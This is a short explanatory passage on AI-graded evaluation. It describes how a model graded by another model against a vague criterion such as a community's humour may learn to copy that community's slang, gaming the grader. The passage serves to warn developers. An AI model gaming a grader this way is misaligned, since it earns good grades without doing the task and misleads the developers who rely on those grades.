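A mismatch can also arise between two AI models. Developers sometimes have one model grade another's answers against written criteria. If the criterion is "fits this community's sense of humour", the grader may apply a category that the model being graded can't work out from its grades. That model could then learn to do something else that gets good grades, such as copying the community's slang. Spangher and colleagues released their tools so that developers can test criteria on particular models before relying on them. A good test result would still not be enough, because one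 model can learn a wrong rule perfectly from another. Developers also need to compare the grades with the judgments of people from that community, especially on jokes that use the slang but aren't funny.
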